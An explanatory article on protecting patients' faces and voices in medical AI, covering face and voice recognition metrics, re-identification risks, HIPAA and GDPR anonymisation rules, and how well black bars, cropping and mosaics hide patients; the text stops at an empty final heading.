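# Protecting patients' faces and voices in medical AI: anonymisation, differential privacy and encryption

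## Why is it hard to separate a patient's identity from the signs of disease?

Doctors read faces and voices for signs of illness, and software now does some of this from photographs, videos and sound recordings. These recordings also show who the patient is. To protect that identity when storing recordings, sharing them or training AI models on them, hospitals and researchers can alter the recording, limit what a model can reveal about any one patient, share something other than the recording, or encrypt it. Altering the recording is harder than it looks, because much of the same data shows both identity and illness.

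To assess ptosis, a drooping upper eyelid, a clinician measures how far the lid has fallen in a photograph of the face taken from the front. The usual measure, MRD1, is the distance from the reflection of light on the cornea to the edge of the upper lid while the patient looks straight ahead. *Use of electronic health records to examine margin-to-reflex distance* gives a normal range of 2.5 to 5 mm, and *Risk of ptosis following eyelid speculum assisted intravitreal anti-VEGF injections* counts a lid as drooping at 2 mm or less, so half a millimetre can matter. Software can also measure MRD1. In *Deep-Learning Model for Iris and Eyebrow Segmentation*, Yoo and Shin (2025) used 612 facial images of 209 ptosis patients to build a system that outlines the iris and eyebrows and measures seven landmarks, including MRD1. In ptosis, the diagnostic signal, meaning the features from which a clinician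 or model recognises disease, is the edge of the lid and its position on the eye.

Face recognition also uses those pixels. In *ROFI*, a study of a face-altering system for eye clinics, Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cropped patients' photographs to a single eye and ran ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, to find the nearest match among the patients' identity-card photographs. It picked the right patient in about 32% of cases from the left eye and 26% from the right. An iris recogniser succeeded on 74% of the photographs, whether whole or cropped. Yet *Developing an AI-Based Model for Lagophthalmos and Bell's Phenomenon Detection* describes an eyelid-closure detector trained only on close-up eye images to protect patients' privacy. A photograph of just the eye may still identify many patients, but blurring it may remove the half-millimetre of detail the clinic needs.

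### Which illnesses show in a face or a voice

Ptosis (a drooping eyelid), misaligned eyes, thyroid eye disease and eyelid tumours are all external eye diseases. In suspected stroke, emergency staff look for weakness in the facial muscles. *SafeTriage* (Cai, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used videos of 113 emergency patients for that purpose. Many genetic syndromes give the face a characteristic shape. *AI-assisted facial analysis in healthcare* (Lei, Dang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that separated children with one of 128 genetic diseases from healthy children with 88% accuracy. Speech disorders are audible, and doctors rate aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, by asking the patient to describe a standard drawing.

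The review by Lei and colleagues also covers Parkinson's disease, hormonal disorders and coronary artery disease. Some of these results are much weaker than others. The coronary model had a specificity of 54%, so it wrongly flagged nearly half of the people without the disease.

How much of a face can be disguised depends on the illness. Ptosis, a drooping of the upper eyelid, affects a small region, so an engineer could in principle change the rest of the face. Stroke shows in movement and asymmetry, which might survive a transfer to another face. A genetic syndrome is harder to separate from identity because the diagnostic signs are the spacing of the eyes and the profile of the whole face, which also help to distinguish one person from another. Voices pose a similar problem because pitch, rhythm and roughness can indicate both a disorder and who is speaking.

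### How a machine recognises a face or a voice

Recognition software first finds the face and shifts the picture so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network then computes an embedding, a list of numbers (often 512) chosen so that similar inputs get similar numbers. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for photographs of the same person and different embeddings for photographs of different people, without specifying which features the numbers should describe.

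One early version of this penalty came with FaceNet, which Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, credit with pioneering the use of triplets. Each triplet holds a photograph *a*, a second photograph *p* of the same person, and a photograph *n* of a stranger. With *d* for the distance between two embeddings, the penalty is

max(0, *d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + *m*).

The loss falls to zero only when the stranger's photograph is at least the margin *m* farther from the first photograph than the second one is. ArcFace and other later systems apply a margin to the angle between embeddings.

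Software commonly compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-number lists (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) have a similarity of 0. The operator picks a threshold and treats any pair above it as the same person. Cai and colleagues used a threshold of 0.68 for frames of their stroke videos. Diagnosis can use the same calculation. GestaltMatcher, a tool for genetic syndromes, compares patients by the cosine distance between embeddings of their faces.

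A speaker recogniser works on sound much as a face recogniser works on pictures. Software cuts the speech into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency, and a network combines the frames into one embedding for the whole recording. Developers train the network to produce similar embeddings for recordings of the same speaker, whatever the words. The survey by Wei and colleagues lists voice among the traits that are enough on their own for re-identification, which means linking a record back to a person after their name has been removed. If a hospital alters the face in a stroke video but leaves the soundtrack unchanged, the patient could therefore still be re-identified by voice.

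### Checking one person, searching many

Checking a patient's claimed identity is a smaller task for face recognition software than identifying an unknown person. When a cataract patient arrives for surgery, the hospital compares their face with the photograph on file under the name they give. The system in *Deep Learning-Based System for Preoperative Safety Management in Cataract Surgery* confirmed the patient in 92.0% of cases at the first attempt and 96.3% after the fourth. Someone who finds a nameless clinical photograph, by contrast, has to search through everyone the patient might be.

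Such searches work well on good pictures. NIST, the US standards agency, reported in 2019 that when the best algorithms searched portraits of 12 million people, they failed to rank the right person first only about 0.1% of the time. Ageing, facial injury and poor images caused most of the remaining errors. Illness and its treatment may therefore give patients a little accidental protection, but not enough to rely on. *Advancement in Human Face Prediction Using DNA* notes that face recognition is less accurate after facial plastic surgery, which includes eyelid operations.

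Evaluators describe a check with two rates, the true accept rate and the false accept rate. Suppose they test the software on 1,000 pairs of photographs that show one person twice and 10,000 pairs that show two different people. If it accepts 950 of the same-person pairs and 10 of the different-person pairs, the true accept rate is 95% and the false accept rate is 0.1%. Each rate means little without the other, because a looser threshold raises both.

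How reliably a face can be identified also depends on the recogniser. On unaltered faces at a false accept rate of 0.1%, *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) reports true accept rates of 90.96% for a FaceNet model, 99.06% for an ArcFace model and 99.62% for the newer AdaFace. NIST's current test is far stricter, allowing one false match per million comparisons. Under that limit, an algorithm near the middle of the field missed only 1.08% of genuine pairs in its best category, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

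A low false accept rate matters for searches because the number of false matches grows with the number of people searched. A search through a million strangers returns about 1,000 wrong candidates at a false accept rate of 0.1%, but about one at a rate of one in a million. An attacker who knows the patient's town, age and clinic can narrow the million to a few hundred, where a mediocre recogniser may be enough to identify the patient.

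The equal error rate measures the accuracy of an identity check in one number. Tightening the check's threshold lowers the rate of false accepts and raises the rate of false rejections, and the equal error rate is the value at which the two rates match. For example, if a system wrongly accepts 5% of impostors and wrongly rejects 1% of genuine matches at one threshold, and both rates are 2% at a tighter one, its equal error rate is 2%. Effective protection pushes this rate towards 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

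The usual measure for a search is the rank-1 rate, the share of searches in which the correct person comes first among everyone in the comparison set. If an attacker runs 200 altered photographs against 1,000 named people and the right name comes first 14 times, the rank-1 rate is 7%, which is 70 times the 0.1% expected from blind guessing. A rank-1 rate means little without the number of people in the set.

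AUROC is mostly used to measure how well a model diagnoses disease. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one. With 4 diseased and 5 healthy patients, there are 20 ways to pair a diseased patient with a healthy one. If the diseased patient has the higher score in 18 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Some privacy researchers also compute AUROC for models that try to recognise patients, hoping for 0.5, which would mean the model does no better than guessing.

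Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement between two sets of diagnoses beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose a doctor reads 100 photographs before and after alteration, calls 50 diseased each time, and gives the same answer for 90. Chance alone would produce 50 matching answers, so kappa (κ) is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If the doctor had called only 10 diseased each time, chance would produce 82 matching answers, and the same 90 matches would give a κ of only 0.44. This is why kappa matters for rare diseases. It does not show that the diagnoses were right, because a doctor who makes the same mistakes on both versions of the photographs still agrees perfectly.

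### Where the recording is exposed

A patient's identity is exposed as soon as the picture is taken. In *Deep learning system for the auxiliary diagnosis of thyroid eye disease*, researchers photographed patients with a smartphone on a stand 25 cm from the face and blurred the photographs to obscure identifying features. In any procedure of this kind, the sharp original exists until somebody blurs it. A thief or curious colleague with the unlocked phone could get it, as could an app with access to the photo library. Some experimental cameras scramble identity in the lens or sensor before a digital picture exists, but most methods start from a fully identifiable file.

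The file then goes to a hospital server or to a doctor on a video call. In the University of Cambridge's *‘Digital mask’ could protect patients’ privacy in medical records*, Haotian Lin of Sun Yat-sen University points out that remote eye care requires patients to share a lot of facial information. An eavesdropper can intercept the file only with access to the network it crosses and either an unencrypted connection or a way to pose as the server.

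To reach stored patient data, an outsider needs a stolen password or a flaw in the system, while an insider may need only their usual login. Hospitals often replace the patient's name with a code, but anyone who holds the list of codes can restore the name. Such data is called pseudonymised, a category with its own legal consequences. If the data includes a photograph, an attacker may not need the list, because face recognition software can match the patient's face to a named portrait.

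Attackers can also target the trained model. In membership inference, an attacker tries to tell whether a given person's data was used to train it. If all the training patients had the same disease, finding out that someone was among them reveals that person's diagnosis. The attacker needs some of the person's data, such as a photograph, and the ability to query the model. In one common method, the attacker also trains imitations of the model, called "shadow" models, to learn how a model's answers differ between cases it has seen and cases it has not. Tian and colleagues ran an attack of this type against their own system. With the attack set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members, it correctly flagged about 1.4% of members, compared with the 1% expected from guessing.

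Public release exposes a patient's recording to the most people. Anyone who downloads the dataset can spend as long as they like trying to identify patients, using free recognition software and named faces from social media. The hospital cannot recall the copies, so an altered photograph has to resist future recognition software as well as today's.

Finally, when a diagnostic model is used on a new patient, it often runs on a cloud company's computers, where the operator may see every incoming image without breaking into anything. Relatives and neighbours can recognise a face or voice unaided. The survey by Wei and colleagues defines face de-identification as preventing recognition by people as well as machines, but only about 15% of the methods it covers include a test on people.

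### The attacker who knows the method

De-identification means any processing that makes it harder to tell whose record something is, without guaranteeing a particular level of protection. How well it seems to work depends heavily on the attacker that testers assume. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve methods for altering faces against three modern recognisers, at a false accept rate of 0.1%. Three methods stopped the recognisers from matching 93% to 96% of faces to their originals, seven stopped at most 27% of matches, and two stopped none. One of the weaker methods used synthetic make-up that its developers had tuned against four other recognisers, and it worked poorly against these three. Wei and colleagues conclude that much of the privacy reported in earlier papers reflects tests against a single, often outdated recogniser.

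All three recognisers in that comparison were off-the-shelf models. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives the attacker a matcher trained on original surveillance pictures of people. When the matcher used original pictures to search the anonymised ones, it still ranked the right person first 16.9% of the time. But this attacker had learned nothing about how the anonymiser works.

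An adaptive attacker knows the protection method, obtains the software, runs it on a public collection of named faces or voices, and trains a network to match each altered recording to unaltered recordings of the same person. If the protection changes every face consistently, the network can learn to ignore the change. A test with an ordinary recogniser would not detect that weakness, so a low rank-1 rate in such a test is a minimum estimate of the risk.

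Altering the recording is in any case a defence against recognition, and several of the attackers above never need to recognise anyone.

| Protection | Threat it answers | Threats it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Altering the face or voice, or defacing a head scan (removing or replacing its facial part) | A stranger runs recognition on a released recording | An adaptive attacker; theft of the original |
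| Training with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on one person's influence on the result | Membership inference against the model | Theft or recognition of the recordings themselves |
| Sharing embeddings, models or synthetic patients in place of recordings | A recipient copies or leaks the originals | Matching or reconstructing a patient from the substitute; membership inference |
| Encrypting data in storage and in transit | A thief or eavesdropper without the key | Insiders with access; anyone who sees the data after decryption |
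| Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it | The company that runs the model looks at the patient's image | Theft of the original at the hospital; whatever the decrypted result reveals |

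## When does the law treat a patient's face or voice as anonymous?

Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that data is de-identified for legal rather than technical reasons, because the law regulates data that identifies a person. A hospital that wants to share eyelid photographs with an AI company therefore has to know whether the photographs still count as patient data. In the United States, it can follow a checklist or ask an expert to judge the risk of identification. In the European Union, the answer depends on whether someone could realistically identify the patient, and it can differ between the hospital and the company.

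### The two US routes

The US Privacy Rule, issued under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient data for them. The rule stops applying to data that they have de-identified by either of two methods, Safe Harbor or expert determination.

Under Safe Harbor, the checklist method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, record numbers and dates of birth. The list includes full-face photographs "and any comparable images", as well as biometric identifiers such as finger and voice prints. The last item covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify a patient.

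This list does not fit faces and voices well. Tian and colleagues found that a photograph of one eye can be enough to identify a patient, even though it is not a full-face photograph. Knowing about such a result does not disqualify the hospital, because under the US health department's guidance, awareness of re-identification studies is not actual knowledge about a particular dataset. The list's term "voice print" usually means the embedding a speaker recogniser stores, not the recording, so a hospital could argue that a recording of a patient describing a drawing is not on the list. But anyone with the software can compute a voice print from that recording.

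Under expert determination, someone with suitable statistical training must find that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is "very small", given other information the recipient could reasonably obtain. The expert must also document the methods and results. This route has no list of identifiers that must be removed, so a face can sometimes stay in the data. But the rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small", and the finding depends heavily on which attacker the expert considers.

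### Is a head scan a picture of a face?

An MRI scan of the head records the skin as well as the brain, and free software can turn the slices into a three-dimensional face. Jeong, Yoo and colleagues (2020), in *De-Identification of Facial Features in Magnetic Resonance Images*, count such a face as a "comparable image" under HIPAA. They cite an earlier experiment in which people matched rendered faces to portraits more often than expected by chance. In their own test, Microsoft's face detector found a face in 46 of 48 renderings of unaltered scans. This shows only that the renderings look like faces, because detecting a face is much easier than identifying its owner. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, describe stronger evidence that patients could be identified, from a 2023 experiment that used deep learning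 to match faces reconstructed from brain scans to public photographs.

The Cancer Imaging Archive, a US government-funded collection of scans for research, took the opposite position. Its *TCIA Data Transfer License for Undefaced Imaging Collections* (2021) classes scans with the face intact as de-identified under HIPAA, while accepting that someone could in theory reconstruct a face and re-identify the patient.

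Jeong and colleagues' reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule than the archive's. A compressed photograph shows nothing until software opens it, and rendering a face from a scan takes little more skill than opening a photograph. The archive's reading does have some support in the wording, since a stack of slices is not a photograph and somebody has to render the face. An archive could avoid the dispute by using expert determination, because an expert can take into account restrictions on who gets the scans.

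### Controlled access to head scans

US institutions have increasingly imposed such restrictions. Under its *Data Usage Policy*, The Cancer Imaging Archive moved collections of brain, head and neck scans that could reveal a face from an open licence to a limited-access one in January 2022. Researchers then needed an account and an approved agreement. Users of the archive also had to promise not to generate facial images that could identify participants. That promise deters honest researchers but does not stop anyone who already has the files from rendering a face.

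The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, proposed going further in a draft policy of December 2025. The policy would require researchers it funds to protect "imaging data of the human face or head regions" through controlled access (NIH, 2025). The definition covers photographs and 3D models as well as scans, so it would include an eye clinic's pictures of drooping lids. A recording from a speech study would more likely fall under the draft's broad category of personal health data, because its biometric category covers only voice prints enrolled in a biometric system.

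To count as controlled access under the draft, a repository would have to review each request in advance, check who is asking, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. User registration alone would not be enough. Researchers could share the data openly if participants had explicitly consented to open sharing and the institution judged the risk to be very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it. The draft has no exception for defaced scans or altered photographs. NIH took comments on it until 18 March 2026.

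NIH (2025) set security and access standards for the controlled-access repositories it supports, and the last of these standards took effect on 25 February 2026. In December 2025 The Cancer Imaging Archive (2025) announced that it no longer hosted controlled-access data directly, and that images from one head and neck cancer collection were temporarily unavailable because of new NIH policies. The National Cancer Institute's *General Commons Detailed Update* lists 35 of the archive's collections, including head and neck scans, as new in another government repository.

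Controlled access also depends on staff to review requests. According to its *Controlled-Access Human Data*, FaceBase restricts access to all individual-level human data, including 3D images. When US government funding lapsed on 30 September 2025, its federal reviewers could not assess new data submissions, and FaceBase warned of delays.

### When a photograph becomes biometric data in Europe

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by specific technical means that allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. Jeong and colleagues' statement that the GDPR classes facial images as biometric data is therefore too broad. A photograph of a ptosis patient in a clinic's files does not meet the definition, even when software measures the eyelid. If the hospital computes an embedding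 from the photograph to check the patient's identity before surgery, the embedding is biometric data. The same distinction applies to a stored voice recording and a voice print computed from it.

For most clinical recordings, whether they count as biometric data makes little practical difference, because they are health data anyway. The GDPR gives health data the same special protection as biometric data used to identify people. A hospital may process either only under an exemption, such as explicit consent, medical care or research with safeguards. The biometric definition matters more for pictures with no medical content, such as the portrait on a staff pass.

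All these protections end if the data is anonymised, meaning that no one can identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on the cost, the time and the technology available. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero.

### Data that is personal for one holder and anonymous for another

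In a case about the failed bank Banco Popular, the Court of Justice of the EU addressed whose means of identifying a person count. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failed banks, had invited comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It passed some of these comments in pseudonymised form to the auditing company Deloitte. Some of the people affected complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB went to court.

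*Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) held that pseudonymised data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people behind the codes. But it also held that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had shared the data, had a duty to inform people that depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the data. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but the same reasoning applies to the GDPR. A hospital that plans to send coded photographs to a laboratory must therefore tell its patients, even if the laboratory could never work out who they are.

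In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed wording, data would not become personal for its holder merely because a later recipient could identify someone from it. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the change. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a July 2026 commentary, still discussed what new guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, would need to provide for the Omnibus.

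That guidance, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), keeps the existing definition but is stricter about later recipients. If a laboratory is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the data is personal for that transfer and, indirectly, for the laboratory too. The guidelines are a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) notes that the final version will replace a 2014 opinion.

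### The three European criteria

The EDPB's draft gives three criteria for testing a dataset. The holder can safely treat the dataset as anonymous if it meets all three. If it fails any of them, the holder has to investigate whether the failure could lead to someone being identified.

**No record isolation** means that no combination of attributes in the data is unique to one person. In a table of 1,000 patients that gives only sex, age band and diagnosis, many patients may share the same entries. Adding a photograph of each patient makes every record unique. Altering the faces leaves the records unique unless several patients share the same replacement face.

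**No linkage** means that nobody can connect a record to information about the same person elsewhere. The EDPB suggests that measurements of a changing bodily state may meet this condition if they are common among patients and nobody has recorded them elsewhere. Faces and voices are unlikely to meet it, since they change slowly and many people post them online. Removing the face from a head scan may not prevent linkage either. Bajar and colleagues converted brain scans into embeddings and, in one dataset, matched up to 99% of them to another scan of the same person.

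**No inference** means that the data reveals nothing specific and meaningful about an individual beyond what general knowledge would. To check this, a hospital can compare what someone could infer from the data with and without the patient's record. A model trained on ptosis photographs can correctly diagnose a new patient without breaking this criterion, because it has learned what ptosis looks like in general. Successful membership inference could break it, because the attacker would learn about a patient from her own data.

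A set of face photographs almost always fails the record isolation test, so its status usually depends on whether someone could identify the patients. That risk must be insignificant for every patient, not just on average. Suppose a recogniser ranks the right name first for 20 of 1,000 altered photographs, a rank-1 rate of 2%. If an attacker can use the recogniser's scores to tell which 20 matches are reliable, those patients have been identified and the dataset is not anonymous. If the scores don't distinguish those 20 from the 980 wrong matches, the attacker has little reason to believe any of them. The EDPB gives a similar example about guessed salaries and concludes that such an attack is not effective enough to count.

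The EDPB counts rogue employees, neighbours, journalists and criminals among possible attackers, and it warns hospitals and other data holders against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify patients. Contracts can support technical protection but cannot replace it, so a promise not to render faces, like the one the Cancer Imaging Archive required, would not be enough to make head scans anonymous in Europe. Data can also stop being anonymous as recognition software improves.

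### A face that a key can restore

Suppose a hospital alters photographs of 1,000 ptosis patients' faces with software that can restore the originals using a secret key, as Tian and colleagues' ROFI system can. The hospital keeps the key and the original photographs, and gives the altered ones to a university laboratory, which will use them for its own research.

In the United States, it is doubtful that the altered pictures qualify as de-identified under Safe Harbor, because they still show full faces and the rule doesn't say how much alteration would take them off its list of identifiers. The key is also a problem. A hospital may attach a re-identification code to de-identified records, but it must not derive the code from information about the patient. Here the hospital made the pictures from patients' faces, and the key can turn the pictures back into the originals.

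Expert determination suits the case better. The US health department's guidance allows it for data that a hospital has turned into codes with keyed hash functions, provided nobody discloses the keys. The expert would need to test whether a recogniser, including one trained by an adaptive attacker, could match the altered faces without the key, and consider whether the laboratory could obtain or guess the key. If the risk is very small, HIPAA no longer covers the altered pictures, even when the hospital itself holds them. It still covers the originals, and giving someone the key counts as disclosing patient data.

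Under the GDPR, the altered pictures remain personal data for the hospital because it can restore the faces. The hospital needs a legal basis for altering and sharing them, and it must tell the patients about the laboratory. For the laboratory, the pictures may be anonymous if its staff cannot realistically get the key and cannot recognise the patients without it. If they could match the altered faces to portraits on social media, the pictures would be personal data for the laboratory even if the key stayed secret. If the laboratory were analysing the pictures on the hospital's behalf, they would be personal data for both, because the EDPB would assess anonymity from the hospital's position.

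The hospital's computer security can also affect whether the data counts as anonymous. The EDPB describes a media company that shares data that could be linked to individuals only by using its confidential files. Because the company's network security is out of date, hackers could plausibly intercept the data and steal the files. That means the data is not anonymous to them, so the company decides to upgrade its security before testing the data again. A hospital that stored its key insecurely would have the same problem. Encrypting the key and the originals would help protect them, and privacy law may require it anyway, but the EDPB does not treat encryption itself as anonymisation because encryption is meant to be reversible.

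If the key leaked, the laboratory's pictures could become personal data again, even though the pictures themselves hadn't changed. The hospital could reduce that risk by deleting the key and the originals, but its doctors could then no longer restore a patient's face.

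## Do black bars, cropping and blurring hide a patient?

Doctors tried to disguise patients in photographs long before face recognition software existed. In *Anonymous Anatomies*, the historian Slobogin (2022) describes black bars over patients' eyes and pictures with the eyes cut out. A 1901 book on thyroid disease shows one woman behind a decorative fan and another under lace. Patients with thyroid disease were hard to disguise because the disease shows in the neck and the eyes. A 1909 atlas shows a pregnant woman with a cloth sack over her head.

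Until the late 1980s, journals often accepted a bar over the eyes as sufficient disguise, according to the editors' magazine Science Editor. Some then stopped accepting it because it did not keep patients' identities confidential. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many journals follow, now calls masking the eyes "inadequate protection of anonymity". Its *Protection of Research Participants* asks for the patient's consent whenever anonymity is in doubt. *Publishing Identifiable Patient Photographs in Scientific Journals* (Roguljić, Šimunović and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey of 13 journals, which found that 87% of attempts to disguise a face were inadequate. The most common method was a black box over the eyes alone.

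Many of these pictures reach people who never open a medical journal. Impact Ethics' *Are Your Medical Photographs on the Internet?* (2025) reports that Google Images shows at least one photograph from most illustrated case reports published online. Of the photographs found there, 65% came from closed-access journals, and the researchers judged almost 11% potentially identifying.

### What people recognise behind a bar

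A bar over the eyes hides ptosis and most other external eye disease, so it is of little use to an eye clinic. It leaves signs of disease visible in the skin, nose, mouth and jaw, but these features also help people recognise the patient. In a randomised trial, Clover, Fitzpatrick and Healy (2010), in *Analysis of methods of providing anonymity in facial photographs*, tested 126 medical students on 30 faces. Students who saw whole faces recognised 82% of them, compared with 69% when the eyes were covered, 68% when the eyes and nose were covered, and 58% when the mouth was covered too. Covering the eyes therefore prevented only about one in six recognitions.

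Preston, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Informed Consent In Facial Photograph Publishing*, showed 16 volunteers celebrities' faces and uncovered each face in steps. At first a black box left only the hair and neck visible, and the volunteers still recognised 55.5% of the faces. By the time the box covered just the eyes and eyebrows, they had recognised about 95%. These percentages exclude faces that a volunteer could not name even when uncovered, which is one reason they are higher than those in the student trial.

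The volunteers also knew that every face was famous, and they could guess more than once. A patient's relatives and colleagues similarly have a short list of people to consider, unlike a stranger reading a journal. *Art of Medicine* (2001) notes that doctors usually share a case because it is unusual, so people who know the patient can sometimes recognise them from the medical details. In the focus groups of *Publishing Identifiable Patient Photographs in the Digital Age*, some participants said they would feel less exposed behind a black bar, though the general view was that it offers limited protection.

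### Filling in the covered features

A generative model can fill the space under a black bar with plausible eyes, and recognition software can then process the result as an ordinary face. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How much of a face is a face*, tested how often the refilled face matches the original. They took 10,000 synthetic portraits and located the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth in each. They applied 15 masks to each portrait, one covering the whole face and the others covering different combinations of features or larger areas. They replaced the pixels under each mask with random noise, so no trace of the original remained there. The image model SDXL then filled the gap, with a prompt for natural features that matched the surrounding skin. The researchers dropped every portrait for which any of the 15 attempts failed, which left 8,702 portraits and 130,530 refilled pictures.

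A free recogniser from the Dlib software library then compared each refilled picture with the original. When the mask had covered only the eyes, it matched 98.87% of the pictures, about the same as for any other single feature (97.98% to 99.93%). Covering three features lowered the rate to between 47.33% and 71.45%, and covering all four lowered it to 33.93%. Larger masks did not reliably help, and one with nearly twice the area gave a similar result.

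The 98.87% figure probably overstates what an attacker could do with a real patient's photograph. Generative models also made the original portraits, starting with an early version of Stable Diffusion, from the same family as SDXL. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic faces may have fewer irregularities than real ones, which would make the missing parts easier to guess. None of the portraits showed a real patient, and a prompt for natural features might well turn a drooping eyelid into a normal one.

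The comparison was also easy because Dlib compared each portrait with an edited copy of itself, in the same pose and light. An attacker would usually have a different photograph from another day. Dlib also checked only one pair at a time, at its default threshold, and the researchers did not test how often it matched two different people. On a standard test in which half the pairs show the same person, Dlib is right on 99.38% of pairs. If its errors are split evenly between false matches and missed matches, it wrongly matches about 0.6% of strangers, and a search through a million people would return about 6,000 wrong names.

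The test may understate the risk in another respect. Dlib's embedding mainly describes the structure of the face, but the skin outside the mask and the hair stay visible. A friend may recognise a mole, a scar or a hairstyle that Dlib largely ignores, so a match rate of 33.93% does not mean that two-thirds of patients would be safe.

Cho and colleagues matched only refilled pictures, so the study also cannot show how much the refilling helped the recogniser. A bar over the eyes leaves the patient's nose, mouth and jaw visible, and these may be enough for a match whatever eyes the model adds. Researchers could check this by running a recogniser on the masked pictures, and then on the same pictures with a stranger's eyes pasted in. If the match rate stayed near 99%, the generative model would have added almost nothing, but the bar would be a poor disguise whether or not the model helped.

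Refilled faces of real people match less well. Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, used ChatGPT and Gemini to remove the medical masks from photographs of 91 US senators, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. At a false accept rate of 1%, 8.1% of the refilled faces failed to match. At a rate of one in a million, 52.3% failed, while ordinary pairs of photographs of the same person almost never did. When ChatGPT refilled one senator's face 100 times, the cosine similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54.

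Cooper and Farid conclude that nobody should use such pictures to identify a person. That is sound advice for a criminal investigation, where a false match can harm an innocent person, but it does little to reassure a patient, since nearly half of the senators' faces still matched at the strictest setting. The visible eyes and foreheads may account for many of those matches, and the AI models may have been trained on pictures of these well-known faces. Some recognition systems also match masked faces to a database without first filling in the hidden part.

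### Cropping to the eyes

Eye clinics often crop photographs to show only the eyes, the reverse of using a black bar. This preserves the lid and the surface of the eye but loses signs elsewhere. Tian and colleagues mention the uneven face of Bell's palsy, skin cancer that extends to the forehead or cheeks, and the facial appearance of an underactive thyroid, which can help in diagnosing thyroid eye disease. A tight crop can also hide the tilted head of a patient with misaligned eyes.

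People find it hard to name someone from the eyes alone, but a crop only a few millimetres larger can make it much easier. The volunteers in the celebrity study by Preston and colleagues recognised nobody from one eye and only 2% of faces from two eyes shown in separate boxes. They recognised 31.6% when the image included the skin around and between the eyes, and 52.4% when it also included the eyebrows.

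Matching a crop to a photograph is much easier. In *A digital mask to safeguard patient privacy*, a study of a computer-drawn replacement face, Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) showed participants a cropped picture with five full faces and an "other" option. Participants chose correctly 91.3% of the time. Having only five candidates probably helped, as did taking the cropped and full pictures from the same videos, where the lighting would have been similar. But a neighbour who suspects who the patient is and compares the crop with that person's social media photos faces much the same task.

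Recognition software can also match crops without refilling. Yang and colleagues used three recognisers to match cropped video frames of 405 patients to uncropped frames from the same videos. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with whole faces. The eye-crop search by Tian and colleagues was harder because it compared the crops with identity-card photographs, but ArcFace identified 73 of the 231 patients from the left eye and 60 from the right.

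Cropping gave no protection against the iris recogniser in the same study, because the cropped pictures still show the iris. To use an iris recogniser, an attacker would need a sharp image of the patient's iris for comparison, which is usually harder to find than a portrait.

### What mosaic and blur do to a diagnosis

A mosaic divides the picture into squares and fills each one with its average colour. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Both remove fine detail first. If an iris 12 mm wide spans 60 pixels, each pixel covers 0.2 mm and a mosaic square 16 pixels wide covers 3.2 mm. That is more than six times the half-millimetre difference in eyelid height that can matter in ptosis (a drooping eyelid).

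Tian and colleagues measured how well mosaics hide patients and how much they interfere with diagnosis. Mosaics prevented a recogniser called AdaCos from identifying 90.91% of patients. But a model that diagnoses eye disease had an AUROC of only 0.61 on the mosaics, not far above guessing. The model had been trained on unprotected pictures, which may explain part of the problem. Training on mosaics might help, but it cannot recover a small growth that the mosaic has averaged away. Doctors also struggled when they looked for disorders of the conjunctiva, the membrane over the white of the eye: their findings on the mosaics and the originals agreed with a κ of just 0.33. At one hospital, doctors using the mosaics missed 15% of the patients with eye disease.

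The protection may also be weaker than the 90.91% figure indicates. The recogniser had to compare mosaics with ordinary identity-card photographs, whereas an attacker who adapted to the method would train one on mosaics. Larger squares would make this attack harder but leave the doctor even less to see.

There is less evidence on blurring in clinical photographs. Tian and colleagues consider it insufficient against modern recognition software but did not include it in their comparison. Preston and colleagues list blurring and coarse pixelation among the methods that researchers still need to test on people.

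### When a crop is still reasonable

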